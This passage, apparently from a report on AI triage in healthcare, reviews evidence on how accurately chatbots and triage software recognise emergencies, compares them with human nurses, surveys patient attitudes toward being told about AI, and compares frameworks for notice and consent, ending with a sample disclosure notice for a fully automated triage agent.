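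In borderline cases, comments from family or friends that made light of the symptoms also raised the rate of changed recommendations from 3 to 13 percent. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care, though nearly all stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. The jaw-pain patient reassures herself when she blames a bad tooth, but the researchers did not test the effect of a patient's own reassurance.

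OpenAI objected to the method. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the service is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for judging a case from a single prompt. The objection is fair, and it applies even more to a clinic's chat agent, whose purpose is to ask questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply, in effect, that real patients make the task harder because they leave out symptoms that a written case would include. A study with real patients would have to test whether good questions make up for those omissions. The Boston study could not test this because it had no emergencies.

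Other tests using written cases produced lower figures. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on respiratory questions. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares ChatGPT and Gemini with the NHS 111 online checker.

| System | Emergency or high-risk cases | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
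| ChatGPT Health, asthma and ketoacidosis | 64 answers | 52% |
| ChatGPT Health, four textbook emergencies | 128 answers | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.5, respiratory | 50 answers | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, respiratory | 50 answers | 16% |
| Grok 4.1, respiratory | 50 answers | 22% |
| NHS 111 online | 5 cases | 1 case |
| ChatGPT and Gemini, same cases as NHS 111 | 5 cases each | None |

The case NHS 111 missed was acute glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can destroy sight. It told the patient to speak to an NHS 111 nurse instead of going straight to hospital, so the nurse could still have caught the mistake. Unlike the rule-based checker, the two chatbots sent a kidney infection to a higher level of care than it needed.

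Another test, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, reports 89 percent accuracy for six models on 50 cases. Half of those cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50 percent. Emergencies are much rarer among people who contact an ordinary clinic, so sending everyone to hospital would nearly always be wrong there.

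Averaging these figures into a single error rate would be misleading, because they depend on which illnesses the researchers chose and mostly concern general chatbots, not the products that clinics buy. Software also changes quickly. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, an older test that used the details of 37 real emergency department patients, found that ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice for 41 percent of them, its successor, ChatGPT 4.0, for 22 percent, and Ada's symptom checker for 14 percent. A clinic that relied on a published figure would need to know that it was still running the version tested.

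Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, mentions a Florida man who sued OpenAI in July, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him. The allegation is unproven, and one lawsuit can't show how often such things happen. The alleged mistake is the one that variant 3 makes possible.

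### A worked example

Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that triage software recognises. If a clinic's software handles 10,000 contacts in a year and 1 percent of them, or 100, are emergencies, it will miss 5 emergencies at a sensitivity of 95 percent and 10 at 90 percent. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any product.

A vendor's figure for overall accuracy is of little use. In this example, a program that never called anything an emergency would classify 99 percent of contacts correctly but miss all 100 emergencies.

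A program can also achieve high sensitivity by raising many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 patients had emergencies, software with 95 percent sensitivity that wrongly flagged a fifth of the other 9,900 would put 1,980 people in the urgent queue alongside 95 real emergencies. Nurses would have to look at about 22 patients to find each emergency. A clinic under pressure would be tempted to reduce the false alarms, and the software would then miss more of the emergencies that are hard to recognise.

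Across all contacts, 1 in 2,000 is a missed emergency at the higher sensitivity and 1 in 1,000 at the lower. British judges have disagreed about whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 is material, so a court could find the average patient's risk either material or immaterial.

The software's average accuracy may not apply to the patient with jaw pain. If 5 in every 100 people with her symptoms are having a heart attack and the software misses a tenth of those, her risk of being a missed emergency is 1 in 200. If it misses 40 percent, because heart attacks without chest pain resemble few of the cases it learned from, her risk is 4 in 200, which British courts would very likely treat as material. A clinic could therefore truthfully quote an overall sensitivity of 95 percent and still leave her with a badly wrong idea of her own risk.

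Sensitivity is hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards, telling a system with 95 percent sensitivity from one with 90 percent would take roughly 430 emergencies for each. If 1 percent of contacts are emergencies, that means about 43,000 contacts per system, or more than four years' worth at this clinic. The clinic would also have to find out what happened to the people the software told to wait, because an under-triaged patient may end up in another hospital without the clinic ever hearing of it. Over-triage is easier to detect, since the patient comes in and staff learn that day that the patient is well.

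### How often people get triage wrong

Software with 95 percent sensitivity misses 5 of every 100 emergencies, which is a reason to avoid it only if the nurses it replaces would have missed fewer. If the nurses would have missed 8, this software misses 3 fewer than they would, while software with 90 percent sensitivity misses 2 more.

*AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) summarises a 2023 audit of human triage in about 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments. The audit compared the urgency level that staff assigned under the Emergency Severity Index with the care each patient eventually needed. Staff assigned the wrong level in 32.2 percent of visits. Most errors were over-triage, and 3.3 percent of visits, about 176,000 patients, were under-triaged.

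The audit's 3.3 percent is not directly comparable with the 52 percent that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, because the audit counted everybody who came in, most of whom were not in danger. The closer comparison is with patients who went on to need a lifesaving intervention, about a third of whom staff failed to put in the most urgent group on arrival. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a patient whom a triage nurse underrates is still in a hospital, where someone may notice that she looks worse, while the patient in variant 3 is at home with an appointment in four days.

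The nurses under-triaged Black patients about 19 percent more often than white patients, and patients who had recently been in intensive care 37 percent more often than others. Software that did as well as these nurses on average might distribute its errors more or less fairly than they did, and a clinic would have to check each group separately to find out.

People also make errors when taking histories. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that physicians often miss important parts of a history and interrupt patients within seconds. In their own study, two patients revealed only in the chat with AMIE that the recorded reason for their visit was not what they really wanted to discuss. But the physicians who reviewed AMIE's conversations found the past medical history inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. No one reviewed conversations between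 those patients and a nurse in the same way.

A chat agent should sometimes be compared with the patient's own judgement rather than a nurse's, because that may be the only alternative at two in the morning. Cotte and colleagues cite research in which people correctly identified 82 percent of emergencies and missed 8 percent of critical situations entirely. A mediocre agent might help a patient who would otherwise decide alone, but harm one who would otherwise have reached a nurse within minutes.

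Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month study that compared a model with more than 500 triage nurses across nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system. Both predicted which patients would need admission, which is a slightly different task from judging urgency. The model was accurate, and adding the nurses' predictions did not significantly improve it. Predicting admission is useful for finding beds, but many admissions are not urgent. A nurse's value in triage may lie in catching the rare patient whom the model gets badly wrong, and a study that counts every admission equally would hardly measure that.

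Software also tends to repeat its errors. A tired nurse may miss a heart attack that a colleague would have caught, but a program that treats jaw pain as dental will do so for every patient who describes it that way, at every clinic that runs it, until somebody notices. The program's average error rate may be the same as the nurses', but patients with that symptom face a much higher risk than the average suggests, and telling them so could help them.

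### Which findings a reasonable patient would weigh

A reasonable patient would probably care little about minutes saved, calls diverted or the share of users who enjoyed the chat. She would care more about AMIE's 90 percent figure, but it concerns lists of diagnoses, and she is deciding whether to wait.

In variant 3, the finding most likely to matter is that most studies of real patients had a clinician close at hand, and the most complete one excluded emergencies. Someone deciding whether to accept an appointment in four days would also want to know if the clinic had never measured how often its software missed emergencies. The clinic could object that an unmeasured risk is not a known risk, and that doctors need not warn patients about speculative risks. That objection is weaker for a new product, because the court in *Mills* treated novelty as a reason for finding a surgical risk material.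 It would fail if the clinic had measured the risk and found that its software did worse than its nurses.

AI triage's weakness on unusual emergencies is especially material to the patient with jaw pain. The evidence comes from written cases and a general chatbot, so a clinic could not honestly quote her a percentage. It could tell her that automated questions may not recognise a serious illness with unusual symptoms. The evidence supports that warning, which is relevant to whether she should telephone.

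In variant 1, the patient would want to know whether the nurse will read her answers. Transcripts went unread in Boston, so a clinic should check that its nurses read the answers before it promises patients that they will.

Variant 2 involves the least to disclose, because a nurse hears the patient directly and the large emergency department study shows no clear sign of harm. But if a hospital used a language model of the kind Jarrett and colleagues tested, a patient with a psychiatric history could argue that the risk was material under *Montgomery*'s particular-patient test. The hospital would do better to test its own tool for the effect and remove any it finds than to warn her, since she could do nothing with the warning except hope that the nurse disagreed with the tool.

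A clinic that volunteers reassuring evidence must also describe it accurately. If it tells patients that a chat agent similar to its own had 100 conversations without a safety stop, it should add that a physician was watching each one.

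## What patients want to know and how they act once told

Surveys show that most patients want clinics to tell them when AI plays a part in their care. Few researchers have studied what patients do once they know, and the findings complicate the case for telling them. Some patients refuse to use the software, and others seem to tell it less than they would tell a doctor.

### Who wants to know

*Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,021 US adults in the summer of 2023. The respondents came from a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits to represent the US population. They watched a video about AI in health care, then rated how true it was that being notified about AI in their own care was important to them, from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (very true). Almost 63 percent chose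 "very true" and about 5 percent chose "not at all true".

Older people cared more about notice, with an average score of 3.57 among those aged 60 and over and 3.14 among those under 30. Women scored slightly higher than men (3.45 against 3.32), and people with some college education scored higher than those who had not finished high school (3.52 against 3.14). White respondents averaged 3.46 and Black respondents 3.21, which Platt and colleagues take as a sign that notice may be necessary but not sufficient. Every group averaged above 3, or "fairly true".

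It is easy for respondents to agree that notice is important, and the wording of the statement may have encouraged agreement. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, got a similar result from a larger survey with a more neutral question. It asked 3,488 adults how important it was that a health care provider tell them about using AI in their care, with answers from "extremely" to "not at all" important. Of those surveyed, 72 percent called it extremely or very important and 7 percent called it unimportant (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

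Pew also asked half of the sample about particular tasks. About 80 percent wanted to know if AI made a diagnosis, analysed a scan or explained laboratory results. The share fell to 72 percent for note-taking, 64 percent for prescription refills and 56 percent for scheduling. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to know about AI use in the three tasks that bear directly on medical decisions.

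Triage was not on Pew's list, but respondents would probably have placed it closer to diagnosis than to scheduling, because it determines how soon someone sees a doctor. A clinic that calls its triage agent a booking tool therefore puts it in the category people care least about.

Many people cannot tell whether AI has been used in their care. Only 16 percent of respondents said that a provider had used it, and 46 percent weren't sure. In a British survey by the Patients Association, a charity, 49 percent of the 243 respondents believed that AI had played a part in their care, but only 10 percent said that anyone had clearly told them so, according to Digital Health News' *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare*.

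### Notice or permission

When pollsters offer permission and notice as separate options, more people choose permission. The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* describes a November 2025 survey by a team that includes Platt. For clinical uses such as diagnosis or choosing a treatment, 54 percent of US adults wanted the provider to ask permission each time, 32 percent wanted only to be told, and 14 percent wanted neither. For administrative tasks such as billing and scheduling, 45 percent still wanted to be asked for permission.

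The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops guidance on AI for health systems, commissioned a survey from the same NORC panel that Platt and colleagues used. The survey offered two kinds of notice, one with a right to refuse and one without. *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (Seigel and Augenstein, 2026), a presentation by two advisers at Manatt Health, reports the results. For help with a diagnosis, 59 percent wanted the doctor or nurse to ask permission, 22 percent wanted notice and the right to refuse, and 1.5 percent were content with notice alone. Answers were much the same for the other uses in the survey. This suggests that many of the people in the Michigan survey who were satisfied with notice assumed they could still say no.

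People who know hospitals well may care less about being able to opt out of AI. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of patient and family advisory councils strongly agreed that all patients should be informed about AI (4.48 on a five-point scale), but were close to neutral on whether patients needed a way to opt out (3.33). They firmly rejected AI that makes treatment decisions on its own (1.38). Twenty of the 21 were white and most had degrees, so their answers are weak evidence of what other patients think.

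### What the news does to trust

Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, found that 66 percent of US adults had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Knowledge of AI made no significant difference to this trust. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less trusting, and those who trusted the health system in general were much more trusting. A clinic that explained its software well would therefore still have trouble reassuring a patient it had treated badly.

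CHAI (2026) reports that AI makes 51 percent of people trust health care less and 12 percent trust it more. In the same survey, CHAI asked how people would react if a doctor or nurse told them AI had been used in their care.

| Use of AI | Would trust the care more | No change | Would trust the care less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or summarising visit notes | 13% | 48% | 38% |
| Helping a clinician make a diagnosis | 13% | 38% | 49% |
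| Mental health support through a chatbot | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Helping an insurer approve care in advance | 8% | 27% | 65% |

CHAI concludes that disclosure may reduce trust unless the clinic also explains who oversees the software and who is accountable for it. More than 80 percent of respondents said clear accountability would increase their trust. None of the uses is triage, but the chatbot is closest to variants 1 and 3 because the patient deals with it directly.

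These are predictions, and people may react more mildly to a real message. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 1,455 members of a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system rated replies to imaginary patients. They preferred replies written by AI to those written by doctors by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but they were 0.13 points less satisfied when the label named AI instead of a human, regardless of who had written the reply. Experience may also change opinions, as in the Boston study, where patients' attitudes to AI improved after they used AMIE. But the polling firm SSRS reports that, in its national polling, the share of Americans open to AI in their care fell from 52 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in January 2026.

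Lower trust in triage advice can sometimes help a patient. If the jaw-pain patient is told to wait four days and trusts that advice a little less because it came from software, she may telephone, which could save her life. But if the software had told her to call an ambulance, the same doubt might keep her at home.

### Swedish patients who had used AI triage

In early 2023, Steerling and colleagues interviewed 12 patients and 14 health professionals who, unlike most survey respondents, had used AI triage. The patients had sought help through an automated chat for problems such as coughs, rashes, insect bites and anxiety. Many patients and some staff saw no need to question the software because it belonged to a health service they trusted. One patient assumed the staff knew what they were doing and said it would be frightening to start questioning them.

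Patients were much less sure who received their answers. One whose doctor asked all the same questions again concluded that nobody had saved or forwarded the answers. Another pointed out that it is worse to assume wrongly that the doctor has read the chat, because the patient won't repeat what was in it and neither of them will notice if something important is missing. Some staff said they read the reports mainly out of respect for the patients who had written them.

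Patients also worried about how the service would store their answers and whether the answers could affect them later, which made them less comfortable giving information. Some had exaggerated their symptoms, and staff had noticed this too. The long list of questions made these patients fear they would never reach a person, and one patient with sleep problems expected to be sent to a web page of advice unless they gave the right answers.

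The interviews cannot show how common any of this is, because only 12 of the 71 patients who offered their contact details took part, and all 12 used the same product. They do show that patients adjust their answers based on what they think the system does with them. If the clinic doesn't explain how the system works, patients will base those adjustments on guesses.

### Consent after a fuller explanation

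Ambient scribes provide the best evidence on how an explanation affects consent, because clinics often ask patients before switching one on. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York. The researchers observed and interviewed 18 clinicians and surveyed 103 patients after a visit with a scribe.

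The 103 patients had already experienced the tool. After receiving basic information about the technology, 84 of them (81.6 percent) consented. Consent fell to 57 of the 103 (55.3 percent) after they received a longer version with details about the AI's features, how the data would be stored and which companies were involved.

Lawrence and colleagues did not test the three additions separately, but patients' other answers suggest that the details about data and companies influenced them. Fifty-nine percent did not want the vendor to have their data, and nearly all said that where the audio went and who could hear it were important to their decision. The patients were young, with an average age of 37, and 82 percent had finished college, so the same text might affect a typical clinic's patients differently.

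Refusals in ordinary clinics are much rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused a scribe after seeing a sign or hearing a short explanation. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2025 survey of British general practitioners, 63 percent of those who used scribes routinely asked for consent, and no more than 10 percent of patients declined. Short explanations and social pressure may each account for part of the difference. One New York physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A patient alone with a chat window feels less of that pressure, so more people might refuse an AI triage agent than refuse a scribe.

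However, refusing a scribe makes almost no difference to the patient, because the doctor types the notes instead, while refusing a triage agent could mean waiting on the telephone. The longer text in New York was largely about what happens to a recording, whereas a full explanation of variant 3 would have to say that no clinician reads the answers before the booking. Patients might mind that more. In total, 63 percent were comfortable with AI that wrote routine notes, but only 30 percent with AI that supported a diagnosis.

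Some patients also expected to censor themselves if a scribe were recording: 35 percent about mental health, 41 percent about sexual health and 51 percent about illegal activity. Triage depends on some of these answers. A nurse who hears about jaw pain may need to know whether the patient has taken cocaine, which can cause a heart attack.

### What people tell a machine

University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how people's descriptions of symptoms change when they believe an AI will read them. Moritz Reis and Wilfried Kunde, psychologists at the university, worked with researchers in Berlin and Cambridge and published the results in Nature Health. They asked 500 people to write simulated reports of two common complaints, an unusual headache and flu-like symptoms. They led participants to believe that either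 an AI chatbot or a human doctor would read the reports, then assessed how useful the reports were for judging urgency.

Reports meant for the chatbot were less useful than those meant for the doctor, even among participants who had the symptoms at the time. They were also about 10 percent shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6. The difference is small, but 27 characters is enough to mention another symptom.

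Kunde suggests that people expect AI to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular about their case, so they see less point in giving details. Doubts about the software's ability and worries about privacy may also discourage them.

Each participant wrote one report and got no follow-up questions. A chat agent that asks good ones could recover some of what they left out. The experiment also compared a machine reader with a human one, but the patient in variant 1 has both, so the experiment does not show how much she would write if the clinic told her that software would ask the questions and a nurse would read the answers.

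A second experiment found a weaker effect when both conversations took place on a screen. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation and say how willing they would be to reveal private information. Everyone read the same conversation, but some imagined it face to face with a doctor, while others saw it as a text chat with either a doctor or a bot. Average willingness was 4.78 face to face, 4.23 in the chat with the doctor and 3.85 with the bot. The gap between the bot and the face-to-face doctor was medium (a standardised difference, or Cohen's d, of 0.59). The gap between the bot and the doctor on the screen was small (0.22) and not statistically significant, so part of the reluctance may come from typing.

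Some people are more open with software. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of AI support for healthy habits, found that participants who kept a diary with the system confided things they would normally keep from other people, such as a relative's death, mainly because they thought it would not judge them. Seeking an appointment is very different, because the patient wants something from whoever reads the answers. A clinic could reasonably expect some patients to tell a chat agent more about embarrassing symptoms, and others to tell it less about everything else.

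### Whether this could justify silence

The Würzburg result complicates the case for telling patients that they are writing to software. Once the patient with jaw pain is told, she can decide whether to telephone instead. But if she carries on, she may write less and leave out the tiredness that makes her jaw pain alarming. A clinic might therefore argue that it keeps its patients safer by not telling them.

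That argument works only if patients who aren't told believe that a person is reading, and the evidence on this is mixed. The Duke patients were about equally satisfied with unlabelled replies and with replies labelled as a doctor's, which suggests that they assumed a human author. But in the experiment by Alsaad and colleagues, people who saw a chat with a named doctor still tended to agree that they had talked to a machine, averaging 5.12 on a seven-point scale. Patients who already suspect a machine will write short answers whether or not the clinic tells them, so the clinic gains nothing by staying silent. With other patients, the clinic gets its fuller history by leaving them with a false belief, and it collects personal details they might have withheld had they known where the details were going.

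The clinic would also have little legal basis for withholding the notice. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court let doctors withhold information that would seriously harm a patient's health, but called this a limited exception. A clinic would have to show that a one-line notice would seriously harm the individual patient, and a 10 percent drop in average length falls well short of that. In California, a generative chat agent must carry a disclaimer, so the clinic could not leave it out.

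The researchers in Würzburg recommend that developers show users examples of good descriptions and program the AI to ask for missing details. They do not suggest hiding the use of AI from patients. The examples would have to be about a different complaint, since a patient with jaw pain might copy a model description of a heart attack. The AI could also explain its questions. One Swedish patient complained that the software, unlike staff, never explained why it needed something.

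The wording of the notice could help too. If Kunde is right that people expect software to overlook what is particular about them, the notice could ask patients to mention anything that seems odd or unrelated. It could also name the nurse who will read the answers, provided that she really will. Because so many patients in New York objected to sharing data with a vendor, a clinic that does not share the answers has good reason to say so. These changes would cost little but are unproven. A clinic could test them by showing patients different notices and having nurses rate the histories without knowing which notice each patient saw.

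Letting patients speak to a human is the remedy that most directly respects their choice. *A Human, Organization, and Technology Perspective on Patients' Experiences* describes an earlier automated history-taking service that five primary care centres in Östergötland, Sweden, tried out in 2019. A recorded message offered callers the chat as an alternative to the usual telephone triage, in which a nurse rings back later in the day. Someone who would tell a chat agent very little could still speak to a nurse. A human option should also reduce exaggeration, since patients who know how to reach a person have less reason to overstate their symptoms to get past the software.

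The Swedish arrangement also shows the limits of letting patients choose a nurse. Once the nurse's slots for the day were full, the telephone system told callers to try again tomorrow. A patient who prefers a nurse but may be having a heart attack could be worse off waiting for a call than answering a competent AI agent immediately. The choice protects patients only if the clinic has enough nurses to respond quickly.

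### Why a preference is not enough to make AI use material

A patient suing under the patient-based standard might cite a survey in which 72 percent of Americans said it was highly important to know about AI in their care. Mello and colleagues similarly cite findings that 60 percent of US adults would be uncomfortable with a physician who relied on AI and that 63 percent want to be notified. They take these findings as evidence that many patients would think differently about care guided by AI.

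Polls are relevant, but they measure whether people want to know something, and the legal test is whether a reasonable patient would give it weight in deciding whether to accept care. People want to know many things that wouldn't change their decisions. For example, more than half of Americans want to know if AI schedules their appointments, yet hardly anyone would turn down an appointment for that reason. Wanting to know something is therefore not enough to require informed consent. Participants in the Consent-GPT survey likewise distinguished between disliking a process and thinking it invalid.

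The reasonable patient is a legal standard that a judge or jury applies, so polls can't determine what it requires. Most patients may be misinformed about AI or may not have considered what they would give up to avoid it. In states with a physician-based standard, patients' preferences hardly matter, and even under the patient-based standard, a general wish for openness doesn't identify a risk to disclose. Legislators, however, can require notice of AI use simply because the public wants it.

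The New York study comes closer to the legal test because the patients made a decision, and 27 fewer of them agreed once they knew more. But they were deciding about a recording, and what they learned was mostly about data and companies, so the result is weak evidence that patients would refuse to let software judge how urgent their symptoms are. It does support telling patients where their answers go. That disclosure would matter most if the clinic profited from the answers, which would bring the case closer to *Moore*. CHAI's respondents were more worried about the sale of health data than about biased algorithms.

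A survey on the jaw-pain case would give people the patient's symptoms and the advice to wait four days. It would tell half of them that a nurse had made the decision and the other half that a program had, then ask what they would do next. If many more people in the second group said they would telephone or go to hospital, the patient would have good evidence that the program's role, which she was not told about, was significant to her decision.

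## What patients must be told and whether they may refuse

Patients want clinics to tell them about AI, but a single hospital stay may involve dozens of AI tools, and no clinic can discuss them all. Clinics need a rule for which tools they may use without telling patients, which require notice, and which require consent. Ethicists have proposed two main schemes, neither designed specifically for triage.

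### Two schemes for choosing between silence, notice and consent

Rose and Shapiro (2024), in *An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices*, sort uses of AI into those that require no notice, notice only, or formal consent. To choose among these, a hospital weighs how independently the system acts, how far it departs from standard practice, whether patients deal with it directly, how much clinical risk it adds, and how much work it would take to notify patients or ask for their consent, which is the only factor that counts against asking. According to Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI* (2024), the framework includes a scoring system and is mainly for administrators who set policy for a whole hospital.

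Susannah Rose told Kusterbeck that patients should take part in a consent process before a hospital uses a tool that makes decisions on its own rather than only informing clinicians. Rose also recommends formal consent if a tool's suggestion would significantly change the treatment plan, and thinks notice may be unnecessary if nothing in the patient's care changes. A test based on changes in care is awkward for triage because a risk score changes the urgency level of only some callers, and the clinic has to decide what to tell them before it knows which.

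Mello's slides, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, sum up a clinic's choice as "Ask, tell, or neither?" Mello and colleagues base that choice on two questions. The first is how great the risk of physical harm is, including how likely the tool's errors are to reach patients. The second is whether patients could do anything useful if they knew about the tool, either by opting out or by changing their behaviour. *Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary from Stanford Law School, explains that a tool calls for consent if it scores high on both questions, notice if it scores high on one, and neither if it scores low on both. Even then, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues want organisations to be open about their use of AI in general.

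The two schemes mostly agree about variant 2, where a nurse handles the call with a risk score on her screen. The software doesn't act alone and the patient never deals with it, so Rose and Shapiro's criteria suggest notice at most. Under Mello's questions, the caller can do little with knowing about the score because she is already describing her symptoms to a nurse. The clinic owes the caller notice only if the nurse often fails to catch the score's errors.

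Rose and Shapiro's criteria and Mello's questions differ more on variant 1, where a chat agent takes the history and a nurse decides. Rose and Shapiro's criteria suggest notice, since patients deal with the agent directly but a human makes the decision. Mello's questions may lead to consent, because the patient can telephone instead or add a symptom the agent didn't ask about, and the nurse cannot detect a symptom that is missing from the summary.

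In variant 3, the software decides alone, and Rose and Shapiro's criteria clearly call for formal consent. Mello and colleagues cover only tools with human oversight, on the ground that autonomous AI in health care is rare. This omission matters more than it did in 2025, because autonomous booking is now open to more than a million patients in England. A clinic that applied Mello's questions anyway would also conclude that it needs consent. But under those questions, the clinic would owe patients less if it closed its nurse line, because they could then do less with the information. Rose and Shapiro's allowance for administrative work has a similar flaw, because the clinic with the fewest staff can claim the heaviest burden.

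The Stanford commentary objects that Mello's scheme relies on human review to catch errors, even though Mello concedes that overwork and automation bias (deferring to a machine) can make that review fail. Telling patients nothing takes the least work, so organisations that cannot measure their risks will tend to choose it. The commentary cites a 2025 survey in which only 8 percent of health care organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. The objection is strong for triage, where a clinic that has never checked its nurses' reviews against the full transcripts should assume that some errors get through.

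The commentary also expresses doubt that patients who are too overwhelmed to absorb notices can act as quality inspectors. That doubt is fair when patients would have to find mistakes in a nursing note, which takes medical knowledge. But the patient with jaw pain doesn't need medical knowledge to notice that nobody has asked whether she is tired.

*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, published in November 2026, usefully adds a level called assent between disclosure and informed consent. Disclosure can be a general notice on a website. Assent is a simple yes, like the one patients give before a physical examination. Informed consent includes a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives. The paper requires informed consent for autonomous tools and for tools whose human reviewers are very likely to defer to them. Assent is enough for a tool of moderate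 risk if the patient can safely refuse it. If refusing would put the patient at greater risk, the clinic has to explain that, which takes a consent discussion. Much of this classification rests on the researchers' own reasoning rather than on their interviews.

| Variant | Rose and Shapiro | Mello and colleagues | Disclosure, assent and consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chat agent, then a nurse | Notice | Notice, or consent if many errors get past the nurse | Assent, or consent if refusing is risky |
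| 2: hidden risk score | Nothing, or notice | Nothing, or notice if many errors get past the nurse | Disclosure, or consent if nurses defer to the score |
| 3: software decides alone | Consent | Not covered | Consent |

Assent seems right for variant 1. The clinic could ask, "Would you like to answer questions from our automated assistant or speak to a nurse?" The question takes seconds to ask, and the patient can act on it.

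### What the clinic should tell patients

Mello's slides list six things to disclose: that the organisation uses an AI tool, what the tool does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the organisation believes it improves care, how the organisation monitors it, and what choices patients have. A clinic can explain its reasons for using the tool and how it monitors it on a linked page. For triage, the clinic should also disclose the chance of a missed emergency and explain what to do if symptoms get worse, because the patient may be at home with nobody monitoring them.

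Telling patients that they are dealing with AI corrects the likely assumption that a person is asking the questions, but they need to know more. Yu (2026) argues in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* that disclosure should describe what the AI is doing in a patient's care and which decisions it can influence.

For triage, the clinic should tell patients that the program decides how soon they will see someone. They could miss the significance of a vaguer description. In *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a survey in Aachen, Germany, 81 percent of patients wanted to hear about AI used in diagnosis, but only 45 percent about AI that sets the order of patients. Only 25 percent were in favour of using AI to set that order. Patients may not think of their place in a queue as a medical decision, although a mistake in it can be fatal.

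The clinic should also state whether a human reviews the decision, and when. If a patient reports symptoms of a heart attack on Friday night and a nurse first reads the answers on Monday, the review comes too late. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, suggest a one-sentence notice that includes the assurance that "a human remains responsible for your care". In variant 3 that would mislead patients, because the clinic may be legally responsible, but they would reasonably take it to mean that a person was looking at their case.

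The chance of a missed emergency matters to anyone deciding whether to wait. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that is 97 percent accurate overall but may be less reliable for people over 75. The warning about a specific group is worth copying, but a triage clinic should report the share of emergencies its software misses instead of its overall accuracy. If the clinic hasn't measured that share, it can still give the general warning about unusual symptoms.

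Advice on worsening symptoms would be worth giving even if the software were perfect, because a minor complaint may become serious within days. The clinic should tell patients the danger signs and repeat them when it confirms the appointment.

Patients should also know what the clinic records and how it uses that information, as Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*. The New York patients turned down an ambient scribe after a longer explanation, which suggests that such information can change decisions. Some of the hospital advisers interviewed for the November framework worried that an error in their records would follow them permanently. Letting patients see and correct the summary would partly address that worry and might restore a symptom the summary left out.

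Patients also need a way to reach a person, and they should be told its hours and the usual wait. If nobody answers the phone at night, patients have little alternative to the program during those hours.

A notice with all this could become too long to read. Li and colleagues propose layers: a single sentence, a 30-second plain-language label, and further detail behind a link. They would then ask the patient to explain in her own words what the AI does, a technique called teach-back. They have not tried this approach on patients, but teach-back has a good record in consent to ordinary treatment. Koliou and colleagues cite a review in which all three spoken methods that quizzed patients or used teach-back improved understanding. They also describe a Korean study in which a language model simplified consent text for liver surgery. The result was easier to read, but reviewers rated its account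 of the risks lower, so a clinician should check any notice that software has shortened.

### A sample notice for variant 3

> If you have chest pain, trouble breathing, sudden weakness on one side, or jaw pain with unusual tiredness, call 911 now. You are about to chat with an AI program, not a nurse. It will ask about your symptoms, decide how soon we see you and book your appointment. No nurse or doctor will check its decision before your visit. The program can miss serious illness, especially when the symptoms are unusual. Mention anything that has changed lately, even if it seems unrelated. If you feel worse after the chat, call us at once or call 911. We keep your answers in your medical record. The company that runs the program keeps a copy for 30 days and may not use it for anything else. To have a nurse decide instead, call 555-0100 between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. A nurse usually answers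 within 20 minutes. Choosing a nurse will not delay your appointment. Do you agree that the program may decide how soon we see you?

Two buttons of equal size, "I agree" and "I want a nurse", would follow the notice, which takes about a minute to read. The warning comes first so that a patient in danger doesn't have to read about data storage, and it would help the jaw-pain patient even if she skipped the rest. A clinic that knew its program missed about 5 in 100 emergencies would add that to the third paragraph. Local rules also apply, such as California's requirement that the disclaimer stay visible.

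Every statement in the notice must be true of the clinic that uses it. If the nurse line takes two hours, the notice must give two hours. In variant 1, the clinic would replace the sentence about checking with "A nurse will read your answers today and decide how soon we see you", and could end the notice with a simple choice between the chat and a call.

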